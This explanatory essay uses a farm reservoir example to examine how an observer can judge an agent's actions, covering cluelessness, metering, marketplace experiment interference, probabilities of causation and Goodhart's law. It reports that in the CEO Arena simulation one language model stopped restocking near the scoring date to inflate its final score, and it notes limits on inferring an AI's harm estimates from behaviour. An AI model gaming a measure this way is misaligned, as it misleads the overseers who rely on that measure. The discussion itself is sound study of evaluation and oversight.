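Other replies rely on patterns of action or on chance, rather than on single acts or equal probabilities. Joanna Burch-Brown argues in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) that statistical theory gives good reason to think certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even when we can't predict what one act will do. Shiller argues that if the world contains enough genuine chance, the distant effects of most acts fade. Which card is on top of a deck makes no difference after a fair shuffle. Similarly, by the twentieth century, the chance of someone like Hitler may have been much the same whether or not Richard spared Angie. Shiller's argument assumes that the laws of nature leave a lot to chance, whereas Greaves discusses a deterministic world. Greaves's reply therefore seems safer for an assessor who doesn't want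 to take a position on physics.

Hájek thinks that consequentialists who rely on actual results have a worse problem than ignorance. Suppose you helped an old lady instead of going to the pub. Hájek says there is no true answer to whether the next coin someone tossed would have landed heads if you had gone to the pub, and still less to which children people would have had. Even if God told you that arriving 17 milliseconds after a certain moment would lead to a wonderful future and arriving after 18 would lead to a terrible one, you couldn't time your arrival that precisely, a problem Hájek calls clumsiness. Short-term comparisons are less affected. If A had drawn 10 units, the reservoir would have ended the month at 60 whichever way a coin landed.

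### Complex cluelessness

Greaves thinks some cases are harder because there are specific reasons to expect large distant effects in each direction and no clear way to weigh them. Charity evaluators can estimate how many children's deaths a mosquito-net programme prevents. But saving children also affects future population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments don't mirror each other as the two stories about the dictator do, so the principle of indifference doesn't justify treating them as equally strong.

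The reservoir can raise the same problem. Suppose that A's restraint this month has a foreseeable benefit of 1 unit, but that a fuller reservoir may attract a fourth farm, which would cost the valley 20 units in the long run. If the restraint raises the chance of this by d, the expected benefit is

1 − 20d,

which is positive only if d is below 0.05. Suppose the evidence supports any figure from 0 to 0.1. The expected benefit then lies anywhere between +1 and −1.

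Greaves considers three rules for agents whose evidence supports a range of probabilities:

- *Liberal*: an action is permissible unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range. A may draw 4 or 10.
- *Restrictive*: an action is permissible only if no alternative is better on any probability in the range. A may do neither.
- *Supervaluational*: if the probabilities in the range disagree about whether an action is permissible, there is no determinate answer. This is the case for both of A's options.

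She finds the third the most promising explanation of why such choices feel so uncomfortable. The first treats the choice like one between two equally good options, which people make at random without worrying. None of the three settles what A should draw.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. By contrast, the forum post *consequentialism and cluelessness* argues that hidden high stakes don't undermine ordinary judgements of expected value. It also argues that what matters doesn't depend on whether we can track it, which seems right as a defence of consequentialism but doesn't help A decide how much to draw.

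Greaves notes that choices of a job or a degree have the same structure, and that most people make them without being paralysed. Unlike Richard, A can look for evidence about the effect that worries it. If new farms have rarely moved to other valleys after their reservoirs filled up, the range for d may narrow to between 0 and 0.02. The expected benefit is then at least 0.6 units, and A should draw 4 under all three rules.

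## What an observer can establish afterwards

Once the month is over and Farm A has drawn 4 units, the reservoir operator can consult the pump meters, the permit register and each farm's harvest figures instead of forecasting. These records show what happened, though they may be incomplete. To judge A's choice, the operator also needs to know what would have happened if A had chosen differently, which no record contains.

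### What the records contain

Noriega and colleagues describe a regulated online system as three connected parts. The *world* is the part of reality that matters for the system's purpose. The *institution* is an abstract description of that part of reality, together with the rules participants must follow. The *technology* is the data, software and equipment that implement the description and the rules. At the reservoir, the world includes the water, pumps and farms. The institution includes the permits and a formula for how each draw changes the water level. The technology includes the meters and the operator's database.

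When an accepted action changes the world, the institution's state and the database must change to match. Noriega and colleagues call this property cohesiveness. They also require integrity, which means that only admitted agents can use the system and that it receives, stores and sends data correctly. They assume that the state is always a finite set of observable facts, so an observer can read it from the database if both properties hold.

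An observer can most reliably establish what an agent did when actions are messages, as Noriega and colleagues require of every interaction in a shared, regulated environment. A bid in an online auction takes effect by reaching the system, so nobody can bid without leaving a record. But a water pump moves water whether or not its meter works, and the database contains only the meter's reading.

An observer who relies on the database therefore misses any unmetered water that a farm takes and effects outside the chosen fragment of the world, such as those on the stream that A's well drains. The observer also can't tell from the database why A drew 4 units, which matters for predicting whether A will save again next month.

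The recorded state can even improve when the world does not. Suppose the operator has no gauge in the reservoir and calculates the level from the meters. A draws 4 units through its meter and another 6 through a hose that bypasses it. The database then gives a level of

100 − 10 − 4 − 10 − 10 = 66,

but the reservoir holds 60. Compared with an ordinary month, the recorded water score rises from 0.20 to 0.32, while the actual score stays at 0.20. A faulty meter could produce the same error without any dishonesty.

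A gauge would show that 6 units are missing, but not where they went. B or C might have taken them, or 16 units might have evaporated instead of 10. The harvest figures would help, because a farm that draws only 4 units from the reservoir and has no other source cannot harvest 10. This is why independent records of the same event are useful even when each is incomplete.

### When the comparison group is affected too

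Even perfect records can't show what would have happened in a given month if the agent had acted differently. The usual way to estimate this is to run an experiment. An online marketplace, for example, might change its fees for a random half of its sellers and compare them with the other half. The comparison works only if each seller's results don't depend on which other sellers got the change. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) gives the technical name for this condition, the stable unit treatment value assumption. Many researchers call it "no interference".

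In a shared space, an agent's action usually affects the agents it is compared with, which can make the comparison misleading. Suppose farms A and B each draw 10 units of water from a reservoir, and the operator pays A to save water and uses B as the comparison. A cuts its draw to 4 units, and B takes part of what A leaves, raising its own draw to 14. The difference between the two farms is now 10 units, but A cut its draw by only 6, and the reservoir gained only 2.

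A measured gain can be entirely displacement. In a small marketplace, for example, ten sellers rent out identical cabins, and 100 guests a month each book one stay. The website tests a badge that makes a guest 1.5 times as likely to choose a given cabin, and gives it to five sellers chosen at random.

| Sellers with the badge | Bookings for each seller with it | Bookings for each seller without it | Total |
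|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | 100 |
| One | 14.3 | 9.5 | 100 |
| Five | 12 | 8 | 100 |
| All ten | 10 | – | 100 |

The experiment shows a gain of 4 bookings per seller, or 50%. But if the website gives everyone the badge, each seller gets 10 bookings, as before. The sellers without the badge are not a fair comparison, because they each lost the 2 bookings that the others gained.

The second row is the relevant one for judging a single seller's action. A seller who gets the badge alone gains 4.3 bookings, but the other nine sellers lose a combined 4.3, so the total doesn't change. An observer who looks only at that seller's accounts would call the badge an improvement.

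Real marketplaces have the same problem. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) explains that when a change leads some sellers to cut prices, demand rises for their goods and falls for everyone else's. The paper also mentions evidence of interference from an email marketing experiment on eBay.

Interference can hide an effect as well as exaggerate it. Suppose a video site tests a new feature on half its viewers to learn how it affects video creators. Every creator has a mixture of viewers with and without the feature, so the site has no separate groups of creators to compare. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) concludes that such an experiment would be expected to show an effect of 0%, whatever the true effect was.

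### Randomising whole groups or periods

One remedy is to randomise whole groups that rarely interact. If the website gave the badge to every cabin in one valley and none in another, sellers in both valleys would average 10 bookings, and the experiment would correctly show no gain.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, tested this remedy on Airbnb by running two versions of a fee experiment side by side. They grouped listings that guests tended to look at in the same search. In a random quarter of the groups, they assigned each listing separately to higher or lower guest fees, and in the rest they assigned whole groups. The fee changes applied only to hosts who had been on the site a long time.

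When Holtz and colleagues assigned fees to listings individually, higher fees appeared to reduce bookings by 0.207 per listing. (They multiplied the raw figures by a constant to keep them confidential.) By comparing this design with one that assigned fees to groups of listings, they estimated that 32.60% of the apparent loss was due to interference. Some guests who avoided the more expensive listings presumably booked the cheaper ones instead, so the difference in bookings overstated the effect of changing everyone's fees. They treat 32.60% as a lower bound on the bias because guests can still choose between listings in different groups, so grouping reduces this displacement without eliminating it.

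The second experiment was less conclusive. It changed the prices that Airbnb suggested to hosts, who could ignore them. Interference accounted for an estimated 54.16% of the apparent effect, but the difference between the two designs was not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to detect anything but very severe interference.

Grouping makes this problem worse, because a thousand listings in twenty groups give the experimenter only twenty independent assignments. *Unbiased Platform-Level Causal Estimation for Search Systems* (2025) reports that grouping raised the variance of estimates by over 30% in the researchers' trials. Holtz and colleagues add that someone has to work out which listings compete with each other, and that most companies' testing software doesn't support grouped designs. A result for whole groups may also not show how the change affected any one seller.

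Another remedy is a switchback experiment, in which a company randomly switches a change on or off for a whole region in each period (*Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments*, 2026). This suits changes that affect everyone in a market at once, such as a new way of matching drivers with passengers. *Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices* (2022) cites its use at the ride company Lyft and the delivery company DoorDash, but notes that it isn't feasible for major changes to what users see on screen.

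Alternating also leaves few independent units. A million rides in 20 regions over 14 days give only 280 combinations of region and day. Regions of unequal size make the estimates even noisier, as *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026) explains. The estimates will also be wrong if effects outlast the period. People used to low prices may buy less when prices return to normal, which would make the normal periods look worse than they are.

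The reservoir operator has even less to work with. There is only one reservoir, so the operator can't randomise groups. It could pay A to save in randomly chosen months and compare how far the level falls in months with and without the payment. Suppose the true effect is 2 units, because B takes over the rest, and the weather makes the monthly fall vary with a standard deviation of 5 units. With n months of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

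5 × √(2/n).

After a year with six months of each kind, this is about 2.9 units, larger than the effect. To bring it down to 1 unit, the operator needs 50 months of each kind, or more than eight years in total. By then B may have planted different crops because it expects to get A's water.

### Rerunning a market with one agent replaced

In a simulation, an observer can run the same market again with a different agent. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) did this with language models that each ran a company. Eight companies competed for the same customers over 500 simulated days. Each started with $500,000 in cash and the same stock. Every seven days, the models could change prices, restocking, advertising, research and other spending. Each model could see public information and its own accounts, but not its rivals'.

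A company's score was its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus the value of what it started with. To find out what difference a model made, Yan and colleagues ran the market again with a fixed rule in that model's place. The rule kept prices at their starting level, restocked to set amounts and spent small daily budgets, without reacting to rivals. The other seven models kept their places and were free to respond, so the comparison measures the model's total effect:

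effect on the market = effect on its own score + effects on the seven rivals' scores.

They did this for all eight models under three random seeds (11, 29 and 47), which fixed the programmed sources of chance in the simulated economy. Including the three runs with all eight models, there were 27 runs. The table gives the average differences for four of the models, in thousands of dollars, with small discrepancies due to rounding.

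| Model | Own score | Seven rivals together | Whole market | Seeds in which the market did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +116 | +350 | +467 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +132 | −221 | −90 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −53 | +109 | +56 | 2 of 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +14 | −98 | −84 | 2 of 3 |

Astra and Sol both did better than the rule in all three seeds, and Sol gained slightly more. Astra's rivals also did better than they had alongside the rule, while Sol's rivals lost more than Sol gained. An observer who saw only Astra's and Sol's own results would have had no reason to prefer Astra. DeepSeek V4 Flash had one bad seed that outweighed two good ones, so its average doesn't reflect what usually happened.

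All three markets with the full set of models lost money overall, so Astra's contribution was to make the loss smaller. Yan and colleagues hypothesize that Sol took more orders from its rivals, while companies competing with Astra cut their spending by more than they lost in revenue. They did not test this mechanism separately.

The market figure also leaves out customers, who may end up with worse products or higher prices if companies reduce their losses by spending less on competing with each other. The experiment therefore shows that Astra made the companies better off as a group, but not that it made the simulated world better.

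The measured effect also depended on what replaced the model. Under seed 11, Yan and colleagues also replaced each model with a policy that never changed anything. Astra raised its rivals' combined score by about $170,000 compared with the rule, but lowered it by about $152,000 compared with the inactive policy. Its effect on the whole market was positive in both comparisons, at about $299,000 against the rule and $77,000 against the inactive policy. For seven of the eight models, the market effect had the same sign in both comparisons. The exception was Qwen 3.8 Max, whose effect went from a gain of $102,000 to a loss of $368,000.

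Effects on particular rivals were harder to estimate. In three runs with the same seed, Astra's effect on Sol was about +$59,000, +$3,000 and +$180,000, because the models don't make the same decisions every time. The average effect over five comparisons was larger than its standard deviation in only four of the 56 pairings of a model with a rival. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that three seeds are too few for informative confidence intervals. They also have not tested whether the results hold under different market conditions or for real firms.

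### From average effects to a single case

An experiment estimates an average over many cases, but an observer often has to judge one. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out how much average rates reveal about a single case. Suppose the stream below the reservoir dries up in 30% of the months when A exceeds its permit, and in 10% of the months when it doesn't. Last month A exceeded its permit and the stream dried up. If A's breaches are unrelated to the weather and anything else that affects the stream, the probability that it would have kept flowing without the breach is at least

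(0.30 − 0.10) / 0.30 = 2/3,

and it could be as high as 1. It is exactly 2/3 if taking extra water never keeps a stream flowing that would otherwise have dried up. That is safe to assume about a stream, though the equivalent assumption about a drug might not be. If A mostly breaks its permit in dry months, the calculation needs a correction, because some of the difference between 30% and 10% is due to the weather.

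According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required that an exposure more than double the risk of a harm before they hold someone responsible for it. If nothing else explains the difference in risk, the probability that the harm would not have happened without the exposure is at least 1 minus the ratio of the risk without the exposure to the risk with it. When the risk more than doubles, that ratio is below 1/2, so the probability is above 1/2. The rule is cautious, because the probability may be above 1/2 even when the risk has not doubled.

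The same reasoning limits what anyone can learn about harm. Suppose 80% of patients do well under the default treatment and 70% do well under the treatment their doctor chose. The choice harms a patient who does badly but would have done well under the default. Out of 100 patients, 80 would do well under the default and 30 would do badly under the chosen treatment. At least 10 patients must be in both groups, and at most 30 can be, so

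max(0, 0.8 − 0.7) ≤ probability of harm ≤ min(0.8, 1 − 0.7).

The possibilities range from the chosen treatment harming 10 patients and helping nobody to it harming 30 and helping 20 who would have done badly under the default. Both extremes produce the same success rates, so even a perfect trial of the two treatments can't show which one occurred. Likewise, for each of the two treatments that Richens and colleagues compare, survival rates alone are consistent with harm anywhere from 0 to 20%.

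These formulas cover yes-or-no actions and outcomes. Shu and Li (2026) prove the corresponding limits for any number of values in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*. An assessor would need those limits if A could draw 4, 7 or 10 units.

### An AI's own estimate of harm

An observer may also want to know whether the agent expected to cause harm. The observer can ask a person, though the answer may not be honest. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer could infer about an AI system from only its decisions and their results.

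They assume that the AI acts as if it had an internal causal model of the world and chose whatever that model rated best. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the setting where the observer watched the AI. In the medical example, the AI must then believe that 80% of patients do well under the default and 70% under the other treatment. But it could believe that the other treatment harms 10% of patients, 30%, or anything in between. The observer can infer only a range for the AI's estimate of harm from its behaviour.

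(The formula printed in their theorem gives limits for a different event, in which the patient does well under both treatments. Their proof defines harm as it is defined here, and for that event Tian and Pearl's limits are the right ones.)

An observer can learn even less about fairness from behaviour. Bellot and colleagues use a definition on which a decision is fair to someone if the AI expects the same result as it would if that person belonged to another group, such as another sex. The observer never sees the same person in both groups, and any behaviour is consistent with an AI that believes its decisions are perfectly fair. On another definition, which compares groups while holding other factors fixed, an observer can use behaviour to narrow the range of what the AI might believe. In their introduction, Bellot and colleagues say that neither perceived harm nor perceived fairness can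 be inferred from behaviour alone. This is too strong for harm, because an observer who can infer that the AI believes between 10% and 30% of patients suffer harm can rule out that it believes nobody does.

The range also depends on what the observer knows about the AI's goal. In one example, designers train a medical AI to improve a biological marker of health, and an observer wants to predict which of two treatments it will prefer for patients whose blood pressure another drug has changed. The strength of its preference for one treatment over the other runs from −1 to 1. If the AI pursues the marker, the observer can conclude from its past behaviour that the preference is at least −0.4. If it pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the marker at least 90% of the time when the marker indicates health, the observer can conclude only that the preference is at least −0.64. If the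 observer doesn't know how the AI's idea of health relates to the marker, the lower limit is −1, so the observer can't rule out any value.

### When agents are paid by the measure

A measure that used to track a goal can stop tracking it once agents have a reason to raise the measure. This is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. It differs from choosing a poor proxy in the first place, because the measure may have been accurate until the rewards began.

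*CEO Arena* contains a mild example. The models were told that only cash and the resale value of stock on day 500 would count, not production capacity, product knowledge or reputation. In one run, Astra set all its restocking targets to zero on day 490 and bought nothing for the last ten days. Its cash rose from about $549,000 to $583,000, and it finished with 53 units in stock. This was sensible because the market closed on day 500. But a real company that had to open on day 501 would have almost nothing to sell, and it would still be a success by the same score.

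Yan and colleagues recalculated the results without the resale value of leftover stock, and the ranking of the models didn't change. As they point out, this doesn't test what the models would have done under a different scoring rule. The recalculated scores also still include the cash from selling off the stock.

Suppose the reservoir operator pays a bonus whenever the level is at least 65 units at midnight on the last day of the month. A delays 6 units of pumping until after midnight. The gauge reads 66, the farms collect the bonus, and by morning the level is 60. Before the bonus, the month-end reading was a good guide to how much water the farms would have for the next month. Now it is 6 units too high. The operator would not have foreseen this from years of accurate readings, because nobody had a reason to delay pumping before the bonus.

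Reading the gauge at a random moment would make this trick much less useful. Delaying 6 units of pumping by one day in a 30-day month would raise the expected reading by only 6/30 = 0.2 units. To make much difference, A would have to delay its pumping for most of the month, which would harm its crops.

Paying for metered savings gives A a reason to use the hose. An honest farm needs a payment that covers its lost harvest, but a farm with a hose loses no harvest and profits from any payment. If the operator offers 1 unit, no farm gains by really saving, but A may still record a saving of 6 units every month. The operator might then wrongly conclude that the scheme is a cheap way to produce real savings.

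A large enough fine would deter A from using the hose, but only if the operator inspects often enough to find it. A gauge in the reservoir may cost less than the inspections, but the operator would still have to find out which farm took the water.

Agents can manipulate the comparison too. Suppose the operator pays each farm for drawing less than it did the year before. If A needs only 7 units a month but knows about the scheme in advance, it can draw 10 this year and collect payment for a saving of 3 units a month next year. The scheme then makes things worse, because it causes A to waste 3 units a month in the first year and saves nothing in the second.

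One precaution is to keep a second measure that carries no reward. The operator could pay according to the meter readings and privately check those readings against the reservoir gauge and the harvest figures. If the meters and the gauge agreed for years but begin to diverge when the payments start, someone has probably found a way to earn the money without saving the water.
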